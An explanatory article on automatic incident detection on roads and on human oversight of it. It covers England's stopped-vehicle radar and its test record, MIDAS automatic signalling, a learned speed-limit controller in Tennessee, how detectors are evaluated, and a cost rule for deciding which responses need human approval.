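# Human oversight of automatic incident detection and dispatch in transport

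## How road incidents are detected and answered, and where people come in

Automatic incident detection uses sensors and software to find incidents on a road without waiting for a driver to phone them in. An incident is any event that blocks or endangers traffic, such as a crash, a stopped vehicle, debris or a wrong-way driver. The alert normally goes to a control room, where a road authority watches traffic, sets electronic signs and sends patrols. The operator on duty arranges the response, which may include dispatch, meaning choosing and sending a patrol, tow truck, ambulance, fire crew or drone.

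Some systems go beyond alerting the operator and change a sign or lower a speed limit within seconds, before the operator has looked at anything. Road authorities therefore have to decide which actions a machine may take alone, which must wait for a person, and how people will find out afterwards if an action was wrong. England's motorways are a good first case because the company that runs them and its regulator have both published accounts of how the process works.

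### One stopped car, step by step

Suppose a car loses power on an "all lane running" motorway, where the former hard shoulder is a permanent traffic lane, and the driver has to stop in a live lane before reaching the next emergency lay-by. National Highways (Highways England until 2021), the government-owned company that runs England's motorways and main A-roads, has installed radar along every open road of this type.

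Detection is fully automatic. The radar has to raise an alert within 20 seconds of the car stopping, a target it meets on average. According to the Office of Rail and Road's *Second annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2023), the alert then appears on the operator's screen and puts the words "report of obstruction" on two message signs upstream of the car. Two signs are used in case one is faulty or already shows a more urgent message. The first warning to drivers therefore goes up before anyone has checked that there is a car. CEPA's *Smart Motorways Stocktake Action Review* (2021), a consultancy's report for the same regulator, describes the sign as a "holding message". It warns of a possible hazard but does not order drivers to change lane. It should stay up only until the operator has found out what is there and either set a more exact message or cleared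 the alert.

Operators verify alerts, and control rooms aim to respond within 30 seconds. The operator turns the nearest camera towards the spot, which took only a few seconds when the regulator's staff watched on a visit. If that camera is out of order, the operator uses one further up or down the road. The picture can still be ambiguous. In test footage from the M20, more than half of the confirmed stops lasted under 135 seconds, so an operator may see a car pulling away, or an empty lane with no way to tell whether the radar was wrong or the driver had left.

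Next the operator classifies the event, and the signs depend on how sure he or she is. Under Highways England's *Policy for using variable signs and signals (VSS)* (2020), a report from anyone outside a list of approved sources normally counts as unconfirmed. The operator responds with a speed limit of at most 60 mph and a sign beginning "REPORT OF". Once an approved source confirms the details, the operator sets signals for the particular lane. But operators must treat any report of a wrong-way driver as confirmed, whoever makes it, and set 20 mph in both directions.

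For the stalled car, the operator closes the lane by hand, setting a red X above it and a speed limit of 40 mph or lower alongside, and then sends a traffic officer from the company's own patrols. National Highways' *Stopped vehicle detection upgrades* gives the same sequence: see the incident on camera, close lanes, send an officer. On stretches where emergency areas are more than a mile apart, officers arrived in under ten minutes on average in the year to August 2023, though the averages for the East and South East regions were slightly over ten minutes.

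The radar shortens the time before anybody notices the car, but not the ten minutes after that. IBI Group's *Stationary Vehicle Detection System (SVD) Monitoring* (2016), a study for Highways England, estimated a potential benefit-cost ratio of 1.42 for a 20 km scheme, provided staff stay free to respond to alerts and send help as soon as the alerts come in.

The traffic officer stays until the incident is over. While officers are working on the carriageway, the control room may not relax any signal without the consent of the officer in charge of the scene. When the road is clear, a final signal downstream shows drivers that the restriction has ended.

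### Sensors, and the software behind them

An inductive loop is a coil of cable under the road surface whose electrical properties change when a vehicle passes over it. A magnetometer, mounted in the road surface, detects the disturbance a vehicle causes in the earth's magnetic field. These sensors measure passing traffic, so they reveal an incident only through its effects, usually a queue. The Design Manual for Roads and Bridges' *Detection on the Motorway and Trunk Road Network* (2018), a British engineering standard, gives animals on the motorway as an example of an incident that is hard to detect this way. A car that stalls at three in the morning may also cause no queue. Newer roadside radar detects the stationary vehicle itself, which is why National Highways added it.

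Video analysis software searches camera images for stopped vehicles or congestion. Highways England finished a first trial in 2020 and reported high precision. CEPA still expected video to remain second to radar in England, because each camera points one way at a time, staff have to turn it manually, and camera feeds are not always reliable. The first two objections concern steerable cameras and would not apply to a fixed camera pointed at one stretch of road.

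Vehicles can also send alerts themselves. Car makers have fitted eCall to all newly approved models of car and light van since 2018, according to CEDR, the association of Europe's national road directors. When an airbag deploys or somebody presses an SOS button, the vehicle opens a voice call to an emergency call centre. Detection may be automatic, but call centre staff still verify the incident by talking to the people in the vehicle. Mobile phone data can also be used instead of roadside detectors, with some loss of privacy.

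Software interprets the readings from any sensor, using either a fixed rule or a learned model. With a fixed rule, engineers write down the condition for an alert. England's queue detectors use a rule called HIOCC, for "high occupancy", which takes the speed of traffic and the share of time that vehicles spend over the detector and raises an alert when traffic is stationary or nearly so. With a learned model, developers train the software on examples or in a simulator and never write the condition down. Because HIOCC is a written rule, the Design Manual can require it to fire in 99.9% of the cases where it should fire given perfect data. A learned model has no such rule, so it can only be judged against a record of what happened on the road.

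The label "AI" does not separate the two. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Role and Use Within State DOTs* (Egge, Tate and colleagues, 2026), a survey of American state transport departments, sorts AI into four levels, the lowest of which is rule-based software such as pre-timed traffic signals. Neither National Highways nor its regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, describes the English radar as a learned model. National Highways' trials of AI on stopped vehicles since 2023 have used recorded footage to score the radar after the event. The company was still investigating that use during 2025, according to the regulator's *Fourth annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2026).

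### MIDAS: speed limits that nobody approves

Machines were setting motorway signals without human approval long before the current wave of AI. England's system is called Motorway Incident Detection and Automatic Signalling (MIDAS). According to *Motorway Incident Detection and Automatic Signalling* on the AARoads Wiki, a reference site for road enthusiasts, MIDAS first ran on the M25 and replaced a system on trial along 83 km of the M1 in 1989. It had a national standard by December 1994. The Highways Agency's *Motorway Incident Detection and Automatic Signalling (MIDAS)* (1994) describes the main aim as protecting the back of a queue by warning approaching traffic, with a speed and accuracy "unattainable by manually operated systems".

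Detectors, now about 500 metres apart, measure speed and occupancy in each lane. When the HIOCC condition holds, the roadside unit must send its alert within 20 milliseconds. Software in the control centre then requests signals upstream of the queue, which bring traffic down to 60 mph with the message "queue ahead", or to as low as 40 mph with "queue caution". These limits are advisory on ordinary motorways. On smart motorways, which have variable limits and overhead lane signals, they are mandatory and enforced by cameras, so a driver can break the law by exceeding a limit that was set automatically.

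Operators can control MIDAS only by switching it off. Highways England told them to consider doing so where a queue has already formed around an incident, since a 40 mph limit only annoys drivers who are barely moving. They should also disable it inside a full closure and before posting messages to trapped drivers, because it would otherwise overwrite those messages.

MIDAS also filters alerts before operators see them. When traffic slows to 40 mph or below, it suppresses the radar's stopped-vehicle alerts, which would otherwise flood the control room during a traffic jam.

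### Three forms of oversight, four stages of automation

Under *per-decision approval*, a person must approve each action before it happens. For example, the radar may have found the stalled car, but its lane stays open until an operator closes it with the red X.

Under *supervised automation*, the system acts immediately, and a person watches and can cancel or correct the action. The "report of obstruction" sign works this way.

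Under *audit-based oversight*, the system acts alone, and people later review samples, records and outcomes, with power to change or stop it. The nearest example is a learned speed-limit controller on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who built the controller and assessed it on the open road, count about 35 million decisions in its first six months, or roughly two a second. Nobody could approve or usefully watch each decision at that rate, but people can set the system's limits beforehand and study the results later.

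Each action has its own form of oversight, which can change while the sensor stays the same. When Highways England replaced its control room software from 2021, it expected to lose the automatic "report of obstruction" for some months. CEPA says that, as a stopgap, the radar would still raise an alarm and the operator would set the two signs by hand. The software change would thus have moved sign-setting from supervised automation to per-decision approval, with the same alert and the same wording.

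A second distinction helps locate the person in the chain. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides what a system does into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function can range from fully manual to fully automatic, independently of the others. Asking whether a control room "is automated" is therefore too general, as the cases so far show.

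| Response | Sensing | Analysis | Decision | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Report of obstruction" sign, England | Radar | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Red X over a lane, England | Radar, then camera | Operator | Operator | Operator sets the signal |
| MIDAS speed limit, England | Loops or radar | Fixed rule | Fixed rule | Automatic |
| Speed limit on Interstate 24, Tennessee | Traffic sensors | Learned model | Learned model within fixed limits | Automatic |

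Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. Operators who once searched a wall of screens for stopped cars now check a machine's alerts. That takes a different skill, and how well people do it is an empirical question.

### What acts on its own today

Automatic action is better documented in England. Smart motorways make up 446 of the 4,566 miles that National Highways runs, and by 2025 the radar covered 25 all lane running schemes. The signs change without anyone's approval. The Office of Rail and Road compared radar alarms with sign logs from two control rooms over two 24-hour periods and found that 1,670 of 1,719 alarms had changed a sign.

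The system on Interstate 24 is the clearest documented case of a learned model acting on live traffic. It sets variable speed limits but does not send responders to crashes. After training in a simulator, it went live on 8 March 2024 on 17 miles of road with 67 controllers. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes its safeguards. Software removes forbidden choices before the model picks one, and further guards check that the posted limits meet the requirements of the state transport department and its traffic centre. At best, the model ran without the guards intervening 98% of the time. In 2025 the team that built the system reported preliminary figures of 26% fewer crashes and 50% fewer secondary crashes. These figures cover variable speed limits as a whole, so they do not show how much the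 learned model contributed.

Elsewhere in the United States, Egge and colleagues catalogue more than 60 uses of AI in state transport departments, including incident detection, and conclude that it is augmenting staff rather than replacing them. They also expect most agencies to buy AI from vendors, which makes vendors' descriptions important. Mobile VMS's *Stopped Vehicle Detection*, a sales case study covering English road schemes, advertises warning signs whose automation "removes the need for control room input". That is believable for the warning itself, since National Highways' own signs work the same way, but somebody still has to look, close the lane and send help.

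The French supplier Citilog advertises that it analyses 60,000 video streams in 50 countries. This figure indicates how widely detection is sold, but not how many of those streams can trigger a sign change or lane closure without an operator. The English and Tennessee records do not show this for mainland Europe, China, the Gulf or India, where control rooms may divide the work between operators and software quite differently.

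Suppliers themselves mostly argue for keeping the operator. Citilog's *Can AID systems replace Traffic Operators?* (2026) argues that they cannot, and that closing a lane, starting tunnel ventilation and coordinating an emergency response remain a person's responsibility because "accountability cannot be automated". Intertraffic's *Why traffic management will always need humans*, published by the organiser of an industry trade fair, accepts that machines will take over much routine work. But it argues that software trained on past patterns will cope badly with unusual events, such as an overturned trailer full of pigs, and will not know that a certain diversion is hopeless when the schools let out. It expects trained professionals to keep ultimate responsibility for "significant operational decisions".

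Citilog and Intertraffic both have something to sell to the people they are reassuring, and neither offers measurements. The point about local knowledge still holds for diversions and long closures, where there is time to think. It is weaker for the first half-minute after a car stops, when the choice is between an unverified warning and none. The argument also depends mostly on what counts as "significant". MIDAS has been lowering speed limits, some of them legally binding, without human approval since the 1990s, and neither Citilog nor Intertraffic says whether that counts.

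## Testing how well a detector works

An authority that lets software change a motorway sign before anyone has looked at the road needs to know how often the software is right and how fast it reacts. Four measures cover most of this, and all of them require ground truth, an independent record of what happened on the road, usually video that people have reviewed.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Detection rate | Incidents that produced an alert ÷ all incidents |
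| False discovery rate | Alerts that match no incident ÷ all alerts |
| False alarm rate | Checks of a clear road that produced an alert ÷ all checks of a clear road |
| Time to detect | Time of the alert − time the incident began |

The false discovery rate and the false alarm rate both count false alerts but divide them by different totals. The false discovery rate is the probability that an alert is false, so it is the rate operators notice. The false alarm rate divides by the number of times the software checked a road with no incident, so it is usually tiny. Research papers often report "precision", which is one minus the false discovery rate, and "recall", which is another name for the detection rate.

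### How an accurate detector can flood a control room

"Accuracy" normally means the share of all checks that the software got right. That number is nearly useless on a road where incidents are very rare.

Take an invented network with 1,000 camera views, each of which the software checks every 10 seconds. That makes 8,640 checks per view per day, or 8.64 million in all. Suppose 20 incidents happen in a day and the detector finds 85% of them, which is 17. Suppose also that its false alarm rate is 1 in 100,000. The day then brings about 86 false alerts and 17 true ones, so only about one alert in six is real. In general:

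False discovery rate = (false alarm rate × clear checks) ÷ (false alarm rate × clear checks + detection rate × incidents)

In this example, 84% of the alerts are false. If each incident counts as one check, however, the detector made only 89 mistakes in 8.64 million checks (86 false alerts and three misses), and a supplier could truthfully advertise an accuracy of 99.999%. A detector that never raised an alert would score even higher, because it would make only 20 mistakes a day, one for each incident it missed. A detector with 99% accuracy per check would make about 86,000 mistakes a day.

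England allows a false discovery rate of up to 15% for its stopped-vehicle radar. To meet that limit, the invented network could raise at most about three false alerts a day, a false alarm rate of about 1 in 2.9 million.

The calculation is simplified, since successive checks of the same view are not independent. A shadow that causes a false detection at noon will probably cause another ten seconds later, so in practice false alerts come in bursts. Engineers can require several positive checks in a row before the software raises an alert. This removes brief errors, but each extra check adds ten seconds to the detection time and makes the detector miss some short stops.

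The share of test cases that are crashes matters just as much. *Real-Time Lane-Level Crash Detection on Freeways Using Sparse Telematics Data* (2025) describes a detector that looks for crashes in data transmitted by vehicles, using weights and an alert threshold that its developers calibrated beforehand. It found 62 of 83 crashes and raised three false alarms in 491 cases without a crash, so under 5% of its alerts were false (its false discovery rate). But about one test case in seven was a crash. If only one in 1,000 were, the same detector would raise about eight false alarms for every crash it found, and 89% of its alerts would be false. A buyer should therefore ask for the raw counts and for the number of false alerts per day on a road similar to the one where the detector will be used.

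### England's radar fails its first tests

The stopped-vehicle radar on England's all lane running motorways has the fullest public test record of any system discussed here. National Highways set three main requirements for it: a detection rate of at least 80%, a false discovery rate below 15%, and a detection time of no more than 20 seconds. Reviewers test a scheme (one stretch of motorway with its own radar installation) by noting the vehicles that stop in 24 hours of recorded camera footage and comparing them with the radar's alerts.

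*First Annual Assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2022), from the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), reported poor first results from 17 schemes. The radar detected 67.5% of stopped vehicles, taking 47.6 seconds on average, and 74.8% of its alerts were false. No region met the requirement for detection or for false alerts. The system was already live because National Highways had finished installing it six months ahead of the original schedule. ORR said this pace had left little opportunity to apply lessons along the way.

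Each false alert could put "report of obstruction" on signs above a clear road. Operators were supposed to classify 95% of alerts within 90 seconds but classified fewer than 70% that quickly. National Highways blamed part of the delay on "mirroring", which could produce hundreds of alerts in a short burst and overwhelm the control room.

The scoring was also harsh. Reviewers could not verify every event from the footage, and ORR reported the low end of the possible range for detection, reasoning that a system that passed in the worst case would pass in any. According to National Highways, the 74.8% of alerts counted as false included some for real stopped vehicles that needed no action, such as a car in a queue or one that had already driven off. An operator would still have had to look at each false alert.

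### The 2023 retest and the alerts it left out

National Highways then changed the software, which improved the radar's performance and filtered out repeated alerts from vehicles in queuing traffic. The company tried the changes on three pilot schemes, on the M20, M1 and M6, and had installed them everywhere by 14 June 2023. The system did much better in the retest, which covered 21 schemes. It detected 89% of stopped vehicles, with a false alert rate of 6% and an average detection time of 12.2 seconds.

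But National Highways had also changed the test to exclude alerts from outside the radar's defined coverage area and any alerts that reviewers could not fully verify from the footage. The Office of Rail and Road calculated that this removed 3,286 of 3,850 alerts, or 85%.

Reviewers could not verify most of these alerts because the camera had been pointing elsewhere. If it then turned and showed a stopped car, the radar had almost certainly been right, but nobody could tell when the car had stopped. If it showed an empty lane, reviewers could not tell whether the alert had been false. Counting the visible cars as successes while excluding the empty lanes would have inflated the score, so National Highways excluded both kinds of alert. This rule is defensible, but it left a small and possibly unrepresentative sample.

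The regulator asked for proof that the radar itself had improved and that the better results did not just reflect a change in the scoring method. National Highways scored the three pilot schemes before and after the fixes, using both the old and new methods. All three measures improved under both methods. This is good evidence that the fixes worked, at least on those three schemes. It does not show how much of the rise from 67.5% to 89% came from the fixes, and the company did not repeat the double scoring elsewhere because of the time and staff it would have taken. ORR's staff also visited a control room and saw far fewer false alerts than a year earlier.

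In 2024 the trade magazine Highways obtained the results for individual schemes and found that five of the 21 had missed the 80% target. The worst, on the M1 in Yorkshire, had detected 10 of 15 stops. The regulator was right to reply that such small samples called for caution, but the magazine was also right to answer that they were small because National Highways had thrown most of the data away.

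In 2022 ORR described testing each scheme at handover, with repairs and retests until it met the requirements. Later reports assess performance against the targets nationally rather than scheme by scheme. When *Highways* asked how many schemes had passed into normal operation after the retest, National Highways did not answer directly.

A large share of the alerts was certainly excluded, but the exact figure of 85% is unreliable. Subtracting the 3,286 excluded alerts from the total of 3,850 leaves 564, which the regulator gave as the number of stops in the test. But 62 of those stops had produced no alert, so they cannot have been among the 3,850. Highways noted in March 2025 that the regulator's next report had corrected the mix-up.

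That next report, ORR's *Annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network*, covered the unverified alerts again. In the 2024 tests, 1,352 of 2,180 alerts were unverified, and reviewers could link 378 of them to a vehicle that had stopped. In those alerts and the rest of the unverified footage, reviewers found 73 stops for which they could judge whether the radar had detected the vehicle. It had detected 69 of them, or 95%, compared with 86% of verified stops. This gave ORR further confidence that the published results were representative.

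The 95% figure is some reassurance about detection, but less than it seems. Operators have a reason to turn a camera when they get an alert, so a stop that the radar missed is less likely to appear in such footage, which would push the figure upwards.

The gap is much wider for false alerts, because reviewers could not link the other 974 unverified alerts to any stop. The false discovery rate in 2024 was 47% if all of them were false and about 2% if none were. The published figure is 6%. The true rate is probably nearer the low end, given how many stops are brief, but the test alone cannot establish it. On 19 of the 25 schemes tested in 2025, two thirds of alerts were still unverified.

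National Highways also commissioned an independent review, which found the method "capable and statistically meaningful". It recommended looking at more frequent testing, more automation, and longer tests on schemes where few vehicles stop.

### What the 2025 averages hide

In 2025 National Highways tested 25 schemes and found 926 stops, of which the radar detected 786 (85%). The false discovery rate was 5% and the average detection time was 16.2 seconds, so the system met all three national targets. The Office of Rail and Road also reported that 88% of detected stops produced an alert within 20 seconds.

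That last figure leaves out the stops that the radar never detected. The radar detected about 692 of all 926 stops within 20 seconds, or 75%. The magazine Highways had raised the same objection to the 2023 figure, and the regulator confirmed that the magazine had read it correctly. The regulator defended the figure by saying that a missed vehicle has no detection time. That is true, so the percentage should be calculated from all stops to include the missed vehicles.

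| | Target | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schemes tested | | 17 | 21 | 12 | 25 |
| Stops in the test | | – | 564 | 476 | 926 |
| Detection rate | at least 80% | 67.5% | 89% | 86% | 85% |
| False discovery rate | below 15% | 74.8% | 6% | 6% | 5% |
| Average time to detect | 20 s or less | 47.6 s | 12.2 s | 12.9 s | 16.2 s |
| Within 20 s, share of detected stops | | – | 92% | 91% | 88% |
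| Within 20 s, share of all stops | | – | 82% | 78% | 75% |

The bottom row, calculated from the regulator's figures, is the most important one to track. It has fallen every year since the retest, but this may not be a real decline, because the tests covered different schemes each year and roadworks shut down much of the equipment in 2024.

Whether 75% counts as a failure depends on how one reads the specification. As ORR quoted it in 2022, a stop counts as detected only if the system reports it "within the performance limits". If 20 seconds is one of those limits, a late alert is a miss, and the radar fell short of 80% in both 2024 and 2025. National Highways and the regulator, however, treat speed and detection as separate targets. The joint figure is strict, since an alert after 25 seconds is still useful, but it is the closest to what a driver stuck in a live lane would want to know.

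Raising the detection rate may reduce risk less than expected. National Highways' risk model estimated that a radar meeting the requirements would cut the risk from a vehicle stopped in a live lane by 51.8%, and that 85% detection would increase the cut only to 53.1%. The company had also told the regulator that a higher detection rate would require a longer time to detect, which could offset some of the benefit.

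An average detection time can hide a few very slow alerts. On the M1 between junctions 32 and 35a, the radar detected 13 stops, ten of them within 20 seconds, yet the average was 47.5 seconds, so the other three must have averaged at least 139 seconds. A test report should give the slowest times, or at least the time within which the radar caught 90% of all stops.

The false discovery rate depends on how repeat alarms are counted, since one stopped car can set off several. In 2023 the 502 detected stops produced 1,221 alarms, and another 78 alarms matched no stop. Dividing 78 by all 1,299 alarms gives the published rate of 6%. But the control room software shows an operator only one alarm per location. If each detected stop counts once and every false alarm came from a different place, the rate is 78 out of 580, or 13%. Some false alarms will also have been repeats, so 13% is an upper estimate,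 and it is still within the limit.

Results for single schemes are much less certain than the national ones. Six of the 25 schemes missed the detection target in 2025. One of them, a section of the M1 between junctions 13 and 16, missed it for the third year running. It detected 22 of 29 stops (76%), and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 58% to 88%, using the Wilson interval, which suits small samples. This result could therefore come from a poor scheme or from one that comfortably meets the target but happened to do badly in the test. The same interval for the national figure is about 83% to 87%.

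Adding the same scheme's 2024 result gives 40 of 55, with an interval of about 60% to 83%, which still just includes the target. National Highways says different equipment faults, since repaired, caused the misses in 2023 and 2024. Three misses in a row are still a good reason to investigate. Measuring a rate near 76% to within four points either way would take around 440 stops, or about 15 days of footage at 29 stops a day.

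### Building a test that can find the misses

Missed incidents are the hardest part of ground truth to establish, because nothing draws attention to them. A control room that reviews only its alerts can measure its false discovery rate but not its detection rate. Reviewers should therefore watch continuous footage and list the incidents before they see what the detector reported. Fixed cameras help, since the English test lost most of its data because cameras were facing the wrong way.

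Watching everything is expensive, but other records can fill some of the gaps. Patrol logs, emergency calls, police crash reports and tow truck invoices all contain incidents that somebody noticed without the detector. Suppose patrols attended 40 breakdowns after drivers phoned, and the detector had flagged 30 of them. That suggests a detection rate of 75%, at least for breakdowns serious enough that people call. The calculation must exclude breakdowns that the patrol heard about from the detector.

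Before scoring starts, the testers need written rules on what counts as an incident and how closely an alert must match it in time and place. England's specification calls for a location within 25 metres, and its test excludes vehicles stopped in a queue. Such rules can keep a missed incident from counting as a failure. One crash that the telematics detector missed involved a vehicle that pulled onto the shoulder and caught fire without slowing the traffic. *Real-Time Lane-Level Crash Detection on Freeways Using Sparse Telematics Data* treats this crash as outside the system's scope. That is reasonable for a tool that measures disruption to traffic, but a control room that had bought it to send fire engines would count the miss as a failure.

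The report should include cases that stay unclear. The simplest way to handle them is to publish two results, one counting them all against the detector and one counting them all in its favor. If the detector passes on both, the unclear cases do not affect whether it passes.

A single overall rate can also hide a condition in which the detector fails. Cameras work less well in darkness, fog and low sun. Radar is less affected by these, but growing vegetation can block its view, and the regulator found in 2023 that National Highways had no robust system for noticing this. England requires the radar to cover at least 95% of the defined area in all weather and light, yet a 24-hour test samples only one day's weather. Splitting 29 stops by day and night, wet and dry, and live lane and emergency area leaves an average of fewer than four in each group, too few to estimate a detection rate. Testers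 need to continue until they have enough stops in the rare combinations, or choose days with rain and fog.

Whether the vehicle stopped in a live lane matters most. In 2023 only 112 of the 564 verified stops were in live lanes, where a stopped car is in far more danger, and the rest were in emergency areas. National Highways reported 89% detection in both. With 112 stops, the confidence interval for the live-lane rate is about 82% to 94%, so the result is sound but not precise. The company also studied 1,089 stops from that year's tests and found that 76% had lasted five minutes or less, and that more were for non-emergency reasons than for emergencies. The headline detection rate therefore mostly measures how well the radar detects people stopping briefly in emergency areas.

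The video analysis software that National Highways has been trying out could extend these tests beyond 24 hours and solve the sample size problem. But any stop that both the software and the radar miss would not be counted, so people would still need to watch a random sample of the footage in which the software found nothing.

Finally, developers must test a detector on data they did not use to tune it. The telematics team calibrated its detector on summer data and then ran it unchanged on winter data, which fairly tests whether it works in a new season. However, the published totals combine both seasons, so they include the data used for tuning.

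### Learned video detectors on real roads

Researchers have tested rule-based and learned detectors on a test stretch of Germany's A9 motorway, where roadside sensors recorded traffic for 128 days. *Towards Vision Zero* (2025) reports that the rule-based detector flagged 120 breakdowns, four of them wrongly, a false discovery rate of about 3%. The learned detector's rate was 25%, which the paper attributes to a small training set of 3,725 images. *Enhancing Highway Safety* (2025), on the same stretch, reports a false discovery rate of 20% and a detection rate of 100% for the learned detector on its test set.

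The rule-based result is more useful than the learned detector's because it comes from months of ordinary traffic. Four false alerts in 128 days is about one a month, and a hundred such stretches would produce about three a day, which a control room could handle. But a count of alerts does not show how many breakdowns the rules missed. The learned detector's perfect score comes from a prepared set of accident images, where accidents are far more common than on any road, so it does not predict how many alerts an operator would get in a normal week.

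A drone system from Florida shows how a learned detector's reported performance can look better than the evidence supports. *DARTS* (Li, Kourtellis and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone that flies along a freeway at 200 feet and 10 miles an hour with a thermal camera. Software finds the vehicles in the video, traces their paths over 20 seconds, and draws the paths as an image. A neural network then classifies each image as incident, routine congestion or normal traffic. If more than 10% of the images in a two-minute clip are classified as incidents, the system raises an alarm and shows the operator the video on the same screen for verification.

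The team reports 99% accuracy on 581 test images, which means about five errors. All the images came from 31 videos totalling 58 minutes, and only 12 of the videos showed an incident or its effects. The software cut a new 20-second window every second, so neighbouring images share 19 seconds of the same traffic. The team divided the images, rather than the videos, between training and testing, so many test images must have had near-duplicates in the training set. A network can score well on those by memorizing the training images.

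The alarm thresholds have a similar weakness. The team tried 81 combinations on the same 31 videos, found that all of them classified at least 97% of the videos correctly, and chose one that scored 100%. Only three videos showed routine congestion, the condition that a crash detector is most likely to mistake for a crash. The crews filmed incidents by flying to crashes that the traffic centre had already reported, so the network was trained on little footage of the first minutes of a crash, or of minor crashes that nobody phones in. Training and testing on separate videos, ideally from separate locations, would have given a much more believable score.

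The field test took place on 18 April 2024 on 1.4 miles of Interstate 75. During the three flights, one car rear-ended another. The team later determined that the system had identified the crash at about 17:03. According to records, the Florida Highway Patrol received a report at about 17:05, and the state transport department verified the crash at about 17:15. Li and colleagues describe the system as having detected the crash 12 minutes before the traffic centre did.

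The 12 minutes run from the drone's detection of the crash to the department's verification. The drone detected the crash two minutes before the first report. The 12-minute figure would be fair if an operator had been watching the drone's video and had confirmed the crash at once. The design allows this, but no operator used the system in the test. The drone was also already flying over that short piece of road. The team estimates that one drone can patrol about five miles on a battery, so its lead on a crash elsewhere would depend mainly on where it was at the time.

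One early detection shows that the whole chain, from the camera through the network to an alarm on a map, can work in real traffic with a real crash. The system also distinguished the crash congestion from an ordinary queue that the first flight had recorded at the exit. A single detection cannot establish a detection rate, because a system that catches only one crash in four would still catch its first one a quarter of the time. Three flights of under ten minutes each are also too little to measure how often the system would raise a false alarm. Measuring these rates would require the drones to patrol for months while somebody recorded the crashes they flew past.

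## Deciding which actions need a person's approval first

Whether software may take an action without approval depends partly on how often its alerts are false, which testing can measure, and on how much harm acting on a false alert would do. If one alert in 20 is false, automatic warning signs will sometimes slow traffic unnecessarily, while automatic lane closures will sometimes force drivers to merge at 70 mph when there is no need. The decision also depends on how much harm a delay would do and on how well the approver can tell true alerts from false ones, which is usually the factor authorities know least about.

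### The approval cost rule

The comparison uses six quantities, with illustrative values in arbitrary units below. C has no set value because the aim is to find how large it must be before approval is worthwhile.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that an alert is true | 0.95 or 0.25 |
| V | Value of a prompt, correct action | 100 |
| L | Part of that value lost by waiting for approval | 20 |
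| C | Cost of taking the action on a false alert | open |
| h | Share of true alerts that the approver passes | 0.95 |
| f | Share of false alerts that the approver passes | 0.3 |

If the system acts at once, each true alert gains V and each false one costs C, so the average result per alert is pV − (1 − p)C. If a person must approve first, only a share h of the true alerts lead to action, and each of those is worth V − L because it comes late. The false alerts that the approver passes still cost C each. The average is then ph(V − L) − (1 − p)fC. Acting at once is better when the first average is larger than the second, which rearranges to:

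p[V − h(V − L)] > (1 − p)(1 − f)C

The left side is the loss that approval causes on true alerts. In the example, delay adds an average loss of 0.95 × 20 = 19 per true alert, and wrongly rejecting one true alert in 20 adds another 0.05 × 100 = 5, for a total of 24. The right side is the loss that approval prevents by stopping false alerts, here 70% of them.

At p = 0.95, the left side is 22.8 and the right side is 0.035C, so automation is better while C is below about 650. A wrong action would have to do more than six times as much harm as a right one does good before requiring approval became the better choice. At p = 0.25, automation is better only while C is below about 11. England's stopped-vehicle radar had a p close to 0.25 in 2022 and close to 0.95 in 2025. For any action with C between 11 and 650, that improvement would have been enough to make automation the better choice.

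The quality of the approver moves the threshold too.

| Approver | h | f | Approval pays if C exceeds (p = 0.95) | Approval pays if C exceeds (p = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 380 | 7 |
| As in the example | 0.95 | 0.3 | 651 | 11 |
| Distrusts the alerts | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1,267 | 22 |
| Passes nearly everything | 1 | 0.9 | 3,800 | 67 |

Even a perfect approver causes delay, so when C is below the limit in the top row, L × p ÷ (1 − p), better training or screens cannot make approval worthwhile. An approver who passes every alert adds delay without any protection.

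*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* describes a similar model for teams that review alerts about cyberattacks. Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026) assumed that reviewers approve 90% of true alerts and 5% of false ones. When reviewers went from checking 12% of alerts to checking all of them, the chance of acting on a harmless event fell from 0.126 to 0.007, but the chance of acting on a real attack also fell, from 0.971 to 0.885. The inputs are invented, so only the direction of these changes matters, and it follows from arithmetic, since reviewers who sometimes reject true alerts lower the detection rate. The model leaves out the harm caused by delay, which makes review look better than it is. Reviewers in the model also pick alerts at random instead of starting with the doubtful ones, which makes review look worse than it is.

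The approval cost rule leaves out the operator's time, so it understates the burden of approval. It also treats all alerts as equally likely to be true. If the detector provides a reliable confidence score for each alert, the authority can apply the rule to each one separately, automating the response to alerts that are likely to be true and sending uncertain ones to an operator.

### A sign, a patrol, an ambulance and a lane

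Rearranging the rule gives the lowest p at which an action should be automatic. The next table sets V to 100 for every action, so L and C are relative to each action's benefit. It assumes the same approver as in the example. The values of L and C are guesses, and an authority should replace them with its own.

| Action | L | C | Automate if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning sign | 20 | 5 | 13% |
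| Ambulance | 30 | 40 | 46% |
| Patrol | 5 | 20 | 59% |
| Lane closure | 20 | 300 | 90% |

A warning sign is the easiest case, because a false one makes drivers slow down a little and an operator can clear it with a click. C includes both the harm done each minute until someone corrects the mistake and the harm that nobody can undo. Supervised automation reduces the first part without causing any delay, but if operators are too busy to clear the sign and it stays up for an hour, C grows. Drivers who have passed several warnings about an empty road may also ignore the next one, so some of the harm falls on whoever breaks down later. If these effects raised C from 5 to 50, the sign would need the same 59% as the patrol.

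The patrol is above the ambulance because checking a camera first adds little to the response time. An officer in England takes around ten minutes to arrive, and the check takes half a minute. Sending a patrol car to an empty lay-by does little harm, but automatic dispatch would save so little time that avoiding even this mistake justifies requiring approval. The case for approval would be weaker if the operator took five minutes to look.

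For an ambulance, both the delay and the harm to third parties are more serious. A needless trip can take the crew away from somebody who needs it. The resulting harm may be close to nothing when five crews are idle, but it may be a death when only one is left. A single fixed C for ambulances therefore leaves out most of the problem. The rule also adds up gains and losses, so it gives harm to the next patient the same weight as help to this one. An authority that thinks injuring a bystander is worse than failing to help someone already in trouble can give third-party harm extra weight, which raises C.

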